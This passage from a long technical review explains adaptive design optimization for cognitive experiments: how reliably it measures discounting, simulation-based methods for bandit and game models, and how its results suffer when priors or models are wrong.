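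On each trial, the person chose between $800 later and a smaller amount now, with the computer setting both the delay and the smaller amount. This was compared with a staircase method that used seven fixed delays, from one week to ten years. At each delay, the staircase starts with a choice between $400 now and $800 later. If the person takes the $400, the immediate offer drops to $200, and if they wait, it rises to $600. The steps halve after each answer, so six answers are enough to locate the immediate amount at which the person is indifferent for that delay, which makes 42 answers in total.

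The researchers tested each person twice with each method in the same visit. They measured test–retest reliability by the concordance correlation between the two estimates of log k, which is 1 only if the two estimates are identical for everyone. The 58 students made two visits about a month apart, and 35 patients with a substance use disorder made one.

| Group and method | Highest reliability | Trials needed to reach 0.9 | Average uncertainty in log k |
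|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit, ADO | 0.961 | 7 | 0.122 |
| Students, first visit, staircase | 0.903 | not within 42 | 0.413 |
| Students, second visit, ADO | 0.982 | 6 | 0.098 |
| Students, second visit, staircase | 0.946 | 39 | 0.537 |
| Patients, ADO | 0.973 | 11 | 0.073 |
| Patients, staircase | 0.892 | 27 | 0.371 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the posterior distribution. A value of 0.122 means that k is uncertain by a factor of about 1.13 in either direction, and 0.413 means a factor of about 1.5. (The highest reliability for students using the staircase at the first visit appears as 0.903, although the article also says that the method failed to reach 0.9 in 42 trials.)

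ADO also worked outside the laboratory. When 808 online workers answered 20 questions in each of two sessions, reliability passed 0.9 after 11 questions and reached 0.965. But the uncertainty in log k was higher, at 0.339, almost as high as with the staircase in the patients.

Reliability between visits a month apart was lower, at about 0.8, though ADO reached that level within ten trials. Some of the drop may reflect real changes in patience. The researchers also excluded people whose estimates were unusually uncertain, including 71 of the online workers. Most of them had chosen inconsistently, so a clinic that had to measure everybody could expect somewhat lower reliability.

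The estimate of β, which describes how consistently a person chooses, was much less reliable than the estimate of k. Ahn and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this. Careless answers may be partly responsible, because other researchers have found in simulations that even a small share of them can badly distort estimates of choice consistency. The problem is minor when the goal is to measure patience, but a researcher who wants to separate the noise in a person's choices from their values also needs a reliable estimate of β.

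A long series of ADO questions is tiring, because the most informative questions are usually those on which the person is nearly indifferent. Once the computer has a good estimate, it also tends to repeat almost the same question. Ahn and colleagues mixed in some easy questions to prevent this. An experimenter could also stop when the estimate settles, or choose questions whose predicted choice probabilities cover a range instead of all being near one half. *A Model Guided Approach to Evoke Homogeneous Behavior* proposes choosing questions this way for other purposes.

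### Why a reliable estimate can come from a wrong model

A method can reliably give the same number twice even if the model behind the number is false. Suppose a person discounts exponentially at a rate of 0.035 per day, but the experimenter assumes the hyperbolic model. A reward 20 days away is worth 50 percent of its face value to this person, so questions about that delay give a hyperbolic k of about 0.05. A reward 100 days away is worth 3 percent, which gives a k of about 0.32. Each estimate would be highly repeatable if the experimenter kept asking about the same delay.

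ADO may make this more likely. Ahn and colleagues report that the computer often moved quickly to a small region of possible questions, and that the region was often the same for a person across sessions and visits. Similar questions produce similar answers, and similar answers produce similar estimates, even when the formula connecting them is wrong. The small posterior standard deviations do not show that the hyperbolic model is right either, because the computer assumes that it is when calculating them.

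Comparing ADO with a method that asks different questions provides a better check. In Ahn and colleagues' student group, estimates from ADO and the staircase correlated at 0.73 to 0.90, lower than ADO's agreement with itself. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to noise in the staircase, which is plausible given its lower precision. But the staircase spread its questions evenly over seven delays while ADO concentrated on a few, so the estimates could also have differed because the assumed discount curve was wrong.

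*A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* (Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis, 2023) found larger discrepancies in ordinary, non-adaptive experiments. The researchers simulated data from 11 models, using the questions from three studies, and checked whether fitting each model recovered the parameter values used to generate the data. Recovery ranged from very good to very bad, depending on the model and the questions. In the third study, they also estimated the same people's parameters from different sets of choices, and the estimates generally correlated only weakly. If the model were right and a parameter described a stable trait, well-measured estimates from different questions should agree.

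An even stricter test is to predict a new kind of behavior. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 who chooses between $60 and $100 twenty days later should switch from the smaller reward to the larger when the smaller one is 10 days away. An experimenter can calculate this point in advance from a measured k. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* did so for 107 people, accounting for the fact that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. The individually fitted hyperbolic and exponential models could hardly predict where a person's preference would reverse.

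## Models that can be simulated but not solved

The models of forgetting, gambling and discounting described above each have a formula for the probability of each answer. ADO uses that probability to score a question before asking it and to update beliefs after the answer. Many models of learning and strategy have no usable formula. A researcher can program such a model and run it as often as they like, but cannot calculate the probability of a particular series of choices. Psychologists call these simulator models.

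### Why the probabilities are out of reach

The bandit task is a standard experiment on learning. A person chooses repeatedly among a few options, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the person has to discover. Each choice depends on the earlier choices and payouts, so a model has to assign a probability to the whole sequence. With three options that each either pay out or don't, a trial has six possible outcomes, so 30 trials have 6³⁰ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10²³. Scoring a design exactly requires averaging over all of them.

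Hidden mental states can also make the probability of a person's choices hard to compute. Suppose a person switches between exploring the options and exploiting the best one, without any outward sign. Over 30 trials there are about a billion possible sequences of the two states, and the probability of the observed choices is a sum over all of them. Shortcuts for computing this sum exist when the switching follows simple rules, but not for every model.

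*Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* (Aushev, Clarte and colleagues, 2023) discusses a third case, in which the model is a computer agent that learns its strategy by trial and error. Changing one parameter, such as the reward for a correct answer, normally means retraining the agent.

Researchers often simplify a model until it has a formula, but the simplified version may no longer express their theory. They can instead estimate what they need from simulated data.

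### Estimating information with a neural network

*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2021) applied an existing method called MINEBED to bandit tasks. For each design it considers, the computer draws a model m and parameter values from the prior and simulates a complete record y of choices and payouts. It does this 50,000 times to produce true pairs of m and y. It also makes shuffled pairs, in which the model and the record are unrelated.

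A neural network takes in a pair and puts out a number, T(m, y). Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as large as possible:

L(d) = (average of T(m, y) over true pairs) − (average of e^(T(m, y) − 1) over shuffled pairs)

L(d) can't exceed the mutual information between model and record, whatever the network outputs. Let r be p(m | y, d)/p(m), the factor by which a record changes the probability of a model. A given pair is r times as common among the true pairs as among the shuffled ones, so L(d) equals the average of rT − e^(T − 1) over shuffled pairs. That expression is largest when T = 1 + ln r, where it equals r ln r. The average of r ln r over shuffled pairs is the mutual information.

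A poor network can greatly underestimate a question's value. For the earlier yes-or-no question, model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.5. The question is worth 0.147 bits, or 0.102 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A perfect network would return the full 0.102 nats. An overconfident network that squared every ratio r would return 0.013, and one that ignored the answer and always gave T = 1 would return zero.

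An underestimate matters only if it differs between designs. The records from one design may be harder for a network to interpret than those from another, and the search can then pass over the better design. The estimate can also be too high, because L(d) is a lower bound only when the averages are exact. With a finite number of simulations, a few rare pairs with large values of T can shift the second average considerably. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, a later study by the same group, set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 records to calculate the score, so that the network could not raise it by memorizing its training data. Picking the highest of many noisy scores still tends to favor a design whose score is too high by chance.

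The trained network also provides the analysis, since rearranging the formula for the best T gives

p(m | y, d) = p(m) e^(T(m, y) − 1)

This is convenient, but a flaw in the network can distort the conclusion as well as the choice of design, whereas in ordinary ADO a badly chosen question only makes the experiment less efficient. Networks trained from different random starting values can give noticeably different posteriors, so the researchers trained 50 and averaged the results.

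Bayesian optimization searches the designs by fitting a smooth surface to the scores so far and using it to choose which design to try next. The search scored 400 designs, which took 20 million simulated experiments. The best design would provide an estimated 0.672 nats of information about which of three models was true, compared with 0.526 for the next-best peak on the surface. Three equally probable models have an entropy of 1.10 nats, so the best design should remove about 61 percent of the uncertainty.

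### Three strategies for a slot machine

*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* tested the result on 326 online participants. The candidates were three strategies for the bandit task:

- Win-stay, lose-Thompson-sample: the person tends to repeat a choice that paid out and to leave one that didn't. When leaving, they favor options that are likely to be the best, given the payouts so far.
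- Autoregressive ε-greedy: the person usually takes the option with the best record and sometimes picks at random. They may also have a habit of repeating their last choice, or of avoiding it.
- Generalized latent state: the person is in a hidden state of exploring or exploiting. The state decides what they do when one option has both more wins and more losses than another.

Each person made 30 choices in each of five blocks. The first two blocks were used to identify the strategy, and the other three to estimate its parameters. In the optimized design, the three options paid out with probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.6 in one of the first two blocks, and 1, 1 and 0 in the other. The comparison group received one of ten baseline designs, with probabilities drawn at random from a distribution where middling values were more likely. The researchers took that distribution from an earlier bandit experiment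 with 451 people.

Options that always or never pay are useful even in a study of learning under uncertainty, because they make a person's switches easier to interpret. Once someone has found both options that always pay in the second kind of block, they lose nothing by switching between them. Their choices then show whether they tend to repeat themselves or prefer variety. If payouts were uncertain, a switch might only be a reaction to a loss.

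Unlike in ADO, most of this design was fixed in advance. The computer adapted it once, after the second block, by choosing the remaining blocks to suit the strategy it had just identified. The researchers preferred this partly because participants may notice that an experiment is reacting to them, and because wrong models can do more harm when every question depends on them.

With the optimized design, posteriors over the three strategies tended to have lower entropy, meaning that the network's estimate of which strategy a person used was usually less uncertain. The article plots this for the two groups but does not report the average reduction. In the parameter blocks, the optimized designs also separated the effects of different parameters better for all three strategies.

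The two groups differed sharply in which strategies the analysis assigned to people.

| Strategy | Optimized design (166 people) | Baseline designs (160 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-Thompson-sample | 37% | 36% |
| Autoregressive ε-greedy | 45% | 14% |
| Generalized latent state | 18% | 51% |

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so both should have contained about the same mix of strategies. The difference is far too large for chance (p < 0.0001). The baseline designs may have misclassified many people, which would fit the simulations, in which those designs were worse at recovering the true strategy. Or people may change their strategy to suit the task, perhaps following habit when payouts are reliable and exploring more when they aren't. None of the three models allows for such changes, or for people carrying lessons from one block to the next.

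Lower entropy doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, because a wrong model can also produce a narrow posterior. A better test would be to have the same people complete both kinds of block and check whether the strategy fitted to their choices in one predicts their choices in the other.

The 45 percent share also differs from the result of the earlier experiment, in which a simpler win-stay, lose-shift strategy best described most people. The researchers suggest that what looked like repeating the last success may partly be a drive to be consistent. But even under the baseline designs, the win-stay strategy best described only 36 percent of people, so the new result may be due as much to the different list of candidate models as to the optimized design.

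### Five versions of an economic game

Simulation also helps when every probability has a formula but there are too many to calculate. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018) encountered this problem with a two-player game in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*. The paper extends a design procedure that El-Gamal and Palfrey developed in *Economical experiments* for models of strategic behavior.

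In the game, the world is in state a with probability π and otherwise in state b, and only the first player knows which. The first player can stop, which pays both players 1, or go. After "go", the second player picks left or right, and one player gets nothing:

| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| a | second player gets 2 | first player gets A |
| b | first player gets 2 | second player gets A |

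The second player therefore wants to guess the state, and the first player's decision to go may be a clue. The experimenter sets π and A. In the first of three models, players follow the game's equilibrium, so the second player draws the right conclusion from "go". In the second model, the second player draws no conclusion from "go". In the third, players predict what their opponents will do from how opponents played in earlier rounds.

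A session with five pairs and three rounds has about 35 trillion possible records. Finding the probability of each one for 400 designs and 56,644 combinations of parameter values would take about 8 × 10²⁰ calculations. Balietti and colleagues instead simulated 10,000 sessions per design and estimated each record's probability from how often it occurred. A simpler two-player version had taken 72 hours on a computing cluster, whereas the new procedure took about an hour on a laptop. Counting works only if the same records occur repeatedly, which would hardly ever happen in a 30-trial bandit task with random payouts.

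The researchers emailed 811 experts, and 55 completed the survey. The experts most often chose π = 0.5 and A = 6, the highest payment allowed. The computed design also had π = 0.5, but its A was just above 2, the lowest payment allowed. Experimental economists generally believe that larger rewards make participants more attentive, which may explain the experts' preference. The models' error rates did not depend on A, so the calculation did not include any effect of payment on attention.

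Balietti and colleagues then ran five designs with online workers. The models' likelihoods diverged most in the computer's design and in El-Gamal and Palfrey's 1996 design (A = 3.33). The published version, *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (Balietti, Klein and Riedl, 2020), reports that the optimized design needed significantly less data than the experts' design to distinguish the models. This is good evidence that the computer's scores predicted real differences between designs, but weaker evidence against expert judgment, because few experts replied and those who did had little confidence in their answers.

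As in the bandit study, the winning model depended on the design. The equilibrium model did best overall, but the model of learning from opponents' past behavior won under the experts' design. A fourth model, in which players repeat actions that have earned them rewards, beat the other three in every design. Balietti and colleagues describe adding it after seeing the first results, which normally calls for some caution. However, they did not invent it to fit the data, because their survey had listed it among the candidates a month before the experiments.

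### An exact method that looked slower

Aushev and colleagues compared ADO with two simulation-based methods on 100 simulated people per task. The two methods were a version of MINEBED and their own method, BOSMOS, which evaluates parameter values by how closely simulated answers resemble the observed ones. The researchers expected ADO to do best because it had the exact probabilities.

In the easiest task, ADO was slower than BOSMOS and MINEBED to reduce two kinds of error. Each answer was a number with an average of θ under one model and −θ under the other, where θ lay between 0 and 5. The design variable, d, was the standard deviation of the noise. It could range from 0.001 to 5, and the smallest value was obviously best. After two trials, the average error in θ was 0.04 with ADO, 0.01 with BOSMOS and less than 0.005 with MINEBED. The error in predicting further answers was 0.02 with ADO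 and 0.01 with the other two.

Aushev and colleagues blame poor designs. To keep ADO's running time close to that of BOSMOS, they gave it only a small grid for calculating its scores, and they expect a larger grid would help. This is plausible, but there may be another cause. Their formula for ADO scores only information about which model is true, while both measures on which ADO lagged depend on θ.

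The experimenter needs little more than the sign of the answer to identify the model. A design with a noise level of 0.1 gives about 0.97 bits of information about the model, and one with a noise level of 0.001 gives almost exactly 1 bit. The second design, however, estimates θ a hundred times as precisely. Once the model is known, ADO's score is close to zero for every design, so it gives no basis for choosing the more precise one. Including the parameters in the criterion would change that, but using a larger grid would not.

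ADO was not slower at identifying the right model, which is the task it was optimized for. After one trial, it had done so for 97 percent of the simulated people, compared with about 96 percent for MINEBED and 85 percent for BOSMOS, averaged over the two models. The finding that ADO was slower therefore reflects a measure it was not optimized for, and gives no reason to think that approximate probabilities are better than exact ones.

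The harder tasks gave the opposite result. The table shows the share of simulated people whose model each method had identified after 100 trials, for two models of forgetting and four of gambling.

| Method | Power forgetting | Exponential forgetting | Gambling, average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADO | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Exact probabilities, random designs | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| BOSMOS | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
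| MINEBED | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Regardless of which model was true, BOSMOS chose the exponential model for most people and MINEBED chose the power model for nearly everyone. In the gambling task, neither method scored much above 0.25, the score expected from guessing. BOSMOS predicted gambling choices slightly better than ADO during the first few trials, but ADO predicted them much better by the hundredth.

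The second row shows that random delays were as good as optimized ones in the memory task, so the whole advantage came from the exact probabilities. In the simulation by Cavagnaro and colleagues, random delays had required about twice as many recall attempts as optimized ones. One reason for the difference may be that this version of ADO scored only about 15 delays before each trial.

ADO could not be used on the task that most needed a simulation-based method, in which people had to decide whether a faint signal was present. One of the two models was an agent that had learned its strategy by trial and error. After one trial, BOSMOS correctly identified 77 percent of the people who followed the learned strategy and 76 percent of those who followed the other model. After 100 trials, the figures were 92 and 43 percent, so the average fell from about 77 to 68 percent. With correct updating,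 more data should improve accuracy on average. Aushev and colleagues suggest that small errors in the approximate probabilities may build up over many trials.

MINEBED did worse than guessing in that task, but we can infer little about the bandit study from this. MINEBED was built to estimate the parameters of a single model, and Aushev and colleagues adapted it by running a separate copy for each candidate. The bandit researchers instead trained their networks directly on the model's identity. MINEBED was also far too slow to use between questions, taking more than an hour per trial in the gambling task, compared with just under a minute for BOSMOS.

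In the memory task, BOSMOS kept getting better at predicting people's answers but still chose the wrong model for most of those who followed the power curve. This is another case of model mimicry, and it shows that good predictions don't prove the chosen model is correct.

### Policies trained before the experiment

Methods that learn a design policy, such as deep adaptive design, avoid the wait between questions by training a neural network in advance on simulated experiments. Choosing a question during the real experiment then takes a single pass through the network.

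*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which uses reasoning language models as policies, explains how the training works. The information from a whole experiment equals the sum of the expected information from its steps, so the computer can score the complete record h instead of optimizing every question separately. In the original method, it compares the parameter values θ₀ that generated the record with L alternatives drawn from the prior:

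score = log [ p(h | θ₀) / ( (1/(L + 1)) Σ p(h | θ_l) ) ], with the sum running from l = 0 to L

The average score is a lower bound on the total information. With L alternatives it cannot exceed log(L + 1), so 1,023 alternatives limit it to 10 bits, however informative the experiment is. This version still needs a likelihood, but later versions work with simulator models.

Because the score covers the whole experiment, a policy can learn to choose a question that becomes useful only later, like the earlier question that was informative only when asked twice. Planning ahead in this way would help most in telling models apart. But Aushev and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had not yet applied such policies to that task, and much of the later work still concerns parameters or predictions. Planning ahead often gains little in parameter estimation, but a policy would still save time there.

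A policy also depends on the prior used to train it, so an experimenter who later learns more about the population ordinarily has to retrain the policy to use that knowledge. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, trained a policy that accepts a new prior, or data from earlier participants, as an extra input. A filter compares this input with the current person's answers and discards it if the two don't fit. In four benchmark tasks, the policy learned faster at the start when the extra information was reliable, and did about as well as a policy without that information when it was misleading. Such a filter might have helped in the first forgetting experiment, where one participant's scores distorted the interpretation of the next participant's scores.

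The same approach can speed up the analysis. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) presents a single network for many models of decision making, whereas the usual practice is to train one for each. This could reduce the training needed to add a rival model that nobody had thought of at the start.

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses trained networks to rank planning tasks by how much they reveal about the way a person plans. The rankings closely matched those from a much slower simulation-based calculation. The task with the most expected information was not always the one that made the true parameter values easiest to recover.

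## What happens when the priors or the models are wrong

ADO uses its models both to choose each question and to interpret the answer, so errors in the models can affect both steps. Under prior misinformation, one of the candidate models is right, but the experimenter's prior for its parameters does not match the participants. Under model misspecification, no candidate describes the person at any parameter value. More data will eventually correct a wrong prior if it gave the true parameter values some probability, but will not correct for a missing model.

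### The prior's two jobs

Experimenters often choose a vague prior for inference so that the answers will soon outweigh it. But ADO also uses that prior to score questions, as if it described the people who will take part. With a flat prior on the forgetting rate, ADO picks questions to suit a population in which very fast forgetters are as common as slow ones.

Sloman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an educational test. A student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty x correctly with probability

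p = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^(−2.72(θ − x)))

where 0.2 is the chance of guessing right. Suppose the experimenter expects abilities to average 0, but they really average 2. A typical student will answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so the answer reveals much less than ADO expected. If abilities really average −2, a typical student will get the question right only about 20 percent of the time, almost always by guessing. The many wrong answers then change the experimenter's beliefs more than ADO expected.

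ADO's score measures how far an answer should move the experimenter's beliefs. A larger change in beliefs does not always mean faster learning, and when the prior is wrong, beliefs can move a long way in the wrong direction. In simulations with 1,000 students from each population, the average log probability of the student's true ability rose no faster in the weaker population, because much of the variation in those students' answers came from guessing.

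### Why parameter estimation is safer

If the model is known, the prior affects only the starting probability of each parameter value. It doesn't change the probability of an answer given that value. A power curve with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4 predicts 34 percent recall after 10 seconds under any prior. If the true value starts out ten times less probable than a rival, and each answer typically doubles its odds relative to that rival, four answers are enough to put it ahead.

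In model discrimination, a model's prediction is an average over its parameter prior. A wrong prior changes that prediction and can make the Bayes factor favor the wrong model.

Sloman and colleagues used simulations to test how a wrong prior affects estimation. In the educational test, ADO with a wrong prior gave better estimates after 31 questions than a fixed list of 31 difficulty levels did with the right prior. They also simulated 1,600 experiments to estimate the two parameters of the power model of forgetting, using four kinds of prior. ADO gave better estimates than a fixed set of ten delays with every kind of prior. But the prior mattered more in this task, and the fixed delays with the right prior generally did better than ADO with the two worst priors.

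A flat prior over the parameters did almost as well as the right prior by the end of these experiments. But the true distributions in the forgetting task were fairly close to flat, so a flat prior could do worse in a population with a narrow range of forgetting rates. It may also do worse in a short experiment, which provides less data to make up for a poor prior.

### Why a flat prior is not neutral between models

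Sloman and colleagues then used two priors to compare the power and exponential models of forgetting. Prior A is flat, with a and b equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 in both models. Prior B was chosen to make each model predict a wide variety of forgetting curves. Under prior B, the average starting level a is two thirds, and the average forgetting rate b is 0.2 in the power model and about 0.012 in the exponential model. The table shows the average recall each model predicts under each prior, calculated from the formulas.

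| Delay (seconds) | Prior A, power | Prior A, exponential | Prior B, power | Prior B, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| 12 | 18% | 4% | 43% | 58% |
| 35 | 14% | 1% | 37% | 46% |
| 99 | 11% | 0.5% | 33% | 30% |

The same answer can support opposite conclusions under the two priors. If a person recalls a word after 12 seconds, this is evidence for the power model by about 4 to 1 under prior A, but weak evidence for the exponential model under prior B. A researcher could call both priors uninformative, prior A because it treats all parameter values alike and prior B because it allows for many patterns of data.

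A flat prior on b favors one model over another because b means something different in each equation. With b spread evenly between 0 and 1, 90 percent of exponential forgetters lose half of their initial recall within seven seconds, compared with 67 percent of power forgetters. Making the prior flat over the half-life of exponential forgetting, instead of over b, would give different predictions again. Sloman and colleagues looked for a prior that would be neutral between models but could not offer a general method for finding one.

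### How ADO sped up the wrong conclusion

To measure the harm from a wrong prior, Sloman and colleagues simulated another 1,600 experiments of 100 trials each. The simulated people came from a population that matched either prior A or prior B, and the experimenter used either prior. Half of the people followed the power model and half the exponential. The computer either chose delays from 0 to 100 seconds with ADO or used ten fixed delays ten times each.

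When the prior matched the population, both methods moved steadily toward the true model, and ADO was faster. When it did not, the average log probability of the true model fell at first, and it fell further with ADO.

The table helps explain why. Suppose the experimenter uses prior A, but the person is an exponential forgetter from population B. Such people recall about 58 percent of words after 12 seconds. Under prior A, the experimenter expects 4 percent from an exponential forgetter and 18 percent from a power forgetter, so each recalled word counts as evidence for the power model.

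ADO also starts near the delay at which this error is largest. Under prior A, the most informative first delay is about 50 seconds. An exponential forgetter from population B still recalls about 41 percent of words after that delay, and each recalled word favors the power model by 12 to 1. A single trial at 50 seconds gives an average of 1.4 bits of evidence for the wrong model, compared with 0.1 bits at 1 second. The fixed design runs half its trials at delays of seven seconds or less, where the evidence is less misleading and still helps correct the parameter estimates.

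Inference began to recover once the answers had moved each model's parameters toward more realistic values. Recovery was quicker with prior A and population B than with prior B and population A. Flat priors may adapt faster to unexpected answers, but the simulations cannot confirm this because the population changed along with the prior.

The study's main results may overstate how badly ADO would fail in practice, because they use the average logarithm of the true model's probability, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If that probability is 0.999 in one experiment and 0.001 in another, the average is 0.5, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.03. ADO tends to produce extreme probabilities, and Sloman and colleagues report that it compares better with the fixed design when they average the probabilities themselves.

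The mismatch was also very large. Under prior A, a typical person who forgets exponentially loses half of their initial recall in 1.4 seconds, compared with nearly a minute in population B. A short pilot study would reveal an error of that size. The simulations do not show how small the mismatch must be for ADO to be the better method again.

The same danger exists in parameter estimation when the experimenter wants to know only some of the parameters. For example, a researcher may want to know a person's discount rate but not how consistently they choose. The predicted answers for each discount rate are then averages over the prior for consistency, so a wrong prior can distort them just as it distorts a model's predictions.

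### Correcting the prior

The most direct remedy is to use some questions to learn the parameters before trying to separate the models, as in the 2016 discounting study. This should help in a case like the one above, because a few answers at short delays would show that the person forgets much more slowly than prior A implies. But nobody has compared this approach with ordinary ADO in the mismatch simulations, and the extra questions would be impractical if each one were an unpleasant medical test.

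Hierarchical priors are instead based on data from earlier participants. Kim and colleagues tested their version in simulations of a vision test, in which people try to detect striped patterns of different widths and contrasts. They based the simulated people on data from 147 eye tests, 67 of them on people with amblyopia, or lazy eye. In each simulation, they treated one person as new and the other 146 as earlier participants.

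Before the new person had answered anything, the hierarchical prior provided about 40 percent of the information that randomly chosen patterns and a vague prior would give after 200 trials. ADO with a vague prior started from zero. The result is encouraging, but the new person always came from the same group as the earlier ones, and the same model was used to generate and analyze the answers. The goal was also to estimate parameters rather than to choose between models.

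Hierarchical priors could also help tell models apart. If an experimenter fits the power and exponential models to the same earlier participants, both will predict roughly the recall rates those people showed. The large accidental differences in the table would mostly disappear, leaving differences in the shape of the curves. Kim and colleagues outline an extension that would select a model while estimating each person's parameters, but they did not test it. Some experimenters may have to give everybody the same prior for fairness, for example in an exam.

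### Changing what ADO looks for

Another idea is to use the total entropy criterion, which Borth proposed in 1975 and which rewards ADO for learning about parameters as well as models. Its score has two parts:

I(M, Θ; Y | d) = I(M; Y | d) + I(Θ; Y | M, d)

The first term on the right is the usual discrimination score. The second is the expected information about the parameters once the model is known.

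Sloman and colleagues repeated their 1,600 model-selection experiments with this criterion instead of the usual ADO criterion. It seemed to help when they used prior B with population A, but it made matters worse when they used prior A with population B. One likely reason is that the computer uses the same wrong prior to calculate both terms. A question can score well because, under that prior, it would reveal a great deal about parameter values that hardly anybody in the population has.

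Sloman and colleagues also suggest encouraging exploration by adding the entropy of the predicted answer, H(Y | d), to the usual score, which measures information about the model. This entropy is highest when the answer is hardest to predict. They have not tested the combined score, and it can favor an uninformative question over an informative one. If every model predicts a 50 percent chance of "yes", whatever its parameters, the answer provides no information, but the question still scores 1 bit because of its entropy. A question for which one model predicts 0.99 and the other 0.80 provides 0.08 bits about the model but scores only 0.57 bits in total.

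Simulations can show whether an experiment is vulnerable to a wrong prior before it starts. The experimenter keeps the planned prior, generates answers from several other plausible populations, and checks whether ADO still finds the true model. This check would have exposed the problem with priors A and B without testing any participants. However, it does not fix the design, and it covers only the mismatches that the experimenter thinks to simulate.

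### When no candidate model is right

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, that choosing questions at random can beat adaptive design when the model itself is wrong. They simulated experimenters who wanted to predict responses across a range of questions. Active learning bias is their term for the accuracy lost when an adaptive method collects unrepresentative data.

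In one set of simulations, the true relationship was a quadratic curve, but the experimenter fitted a straight line. After 100 observations, adaptively chosen points gave worse predictions than random ones. When the experimenter fitted a quadratic or cubic curve, both of which can match the true curve, the adaptive method learned faster, but the two methods ended up equally accurate.

As a simpler example, suppose an experimenter fits a straight line to data whose true curve is y = x² for x between 0 and 1. If a straight line were the right model, the best places to measure would be the two ends, because they fix the slope most precisely. The curve passes through 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the fitted line is y = x, which is too high everywhere in between. Its mean squared error over the range is 1/30, compared with 1/180 for y = x − 1/6, the line that evenly spread measurements would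 give. More measurements at the ends would make the experimenter more confident in the worse line.

In this kind of regression, the best measurement points do not depend on the observed answers, so the harm comes entirely from concentrating the data in a few places. In a second set of simulations, the design did adapt to the answers. The experimenter assumed that a simulated person followed expected utility theory and tried to predict whether the person would accept or refuse each of 200 gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. The person actually followed cumulative prospect theory, with parameters that led to choices expected utility could not reproduce.

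In 1,000 simulations of 100 trials each, ADO led to systematically worse predictions than randomly chosen gambles did. When the simulated person followed expected utility, ADO learned faster and there was no lasting difference between the two methods. The bias tended to be larger when the model was further from the truth, although this relationship was weaker for gambles than for the regression.

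These simulations measured how well a single model predicted, so they do not directly test model discrimination. But concentrating the questions can also change which of two wrong models is selected. The 0.29 result described earlier was a mild case, in which the experimenter left out close rivals of the true model. The problem can be more serious when neither candidate is right.

Suppose there are ten questions. For one of them, model A predicts "yes" with probability 0.9, model B predicts 0.5, and the true probability is 0.8. For each of the other nine, A predicts 0.6, B predicts 0.7, and the true probability is 0.7. Model B is exactly right on nine of the ten questions, and if the experimenter asked all ten equally often, the evidence would slowly come to favor B.

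ADO would keep selecting the question on which the models disagree most and never select the other nine, because that question is worth 0.147 bits at the start and the others only 0.008 each. Model A is closer to the truth on that question, and the Bayes factor in its favor would reach 100 after about 31 answers. With random questions, the evidence would instead favor model B, and it would take about 1,000 answers to reach the same level. ADO would quickly produce strong evidence for model A, but the conclusion would hold for only one question.

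### Assuming more noise

Experimenters can reduce active learning bias by assuming that responses are noisier than they seem. In the regression simulations, the bias disappeared when the 2022 study raised the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 1,000. Assuming noisier choices also removed it in the gambling simulations.

Assuming more noise could reduce bias by changing which points the computer chooses or by making the analysis more cautious. To find out, Sloman and colleagues repeated the regressions with the larger noise assumption but kept the measurement points chosen under the smaller one. The bias fell by almost as much, so nearly all of the benefit came from the more cautious analysis. However, each answer then counts for less, so an experimenter whose model was right loses some of ADO's speed.

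*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) builds this caution into the updating rule by replacing the likelihood with a loss function that can give suspicious data less weight. The simplest version raises the likelihood to a power ω between 0 and 1. With ω = 0.5, an answer that would normally quadruple the odds of one parameter value over another only doubles them. The method uses the same loss function to score designs.

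The method was tested on four simulated tasks in which some data were corrupted or the assumed noise was wrong. The task closest to the choice experiments was to learn an agent's preferences from ten choices, each between two baskets of goods. With ω = 0.6, errors were low whether or not the model was right.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. In a study of how a drug's concentration changes over time, half of the measurements could be outliers, and the researchers set ω at 0.2. A loss function designed for outliers often did best on the corrupted data, but the method did worse than standard adaptive design when the model was correct. In the faulty scenarios, the simple power version got worse as data accumulated. An experimenter must choose ω before seeing any data, and Barlas and colleagues have no method for choosing it that suits adaptive experiments.

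### Planning for the worst case

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule from a game. The experimenter chooses a design, and an imaginary opponent changes the distribution of parameters and answers to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The game limits how far the opponent can move from the experimenter's assumptions, because an unrestricted opponent could make every answer uninformative. It covers wrong priors as well as wrong models.

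The solution depends on a number α between 0 and 1, with smaller values allowing the opponent more freedom. The experimenter should update beliefs by

new p(θ) ∝ p(y | θ, d)^α × old p(θ)

When α is close to 1, the score of a design is approximately its usual expected information minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the information gained. The method therefore avoids designs whose expected information is high only because a few possible results would be very informative.

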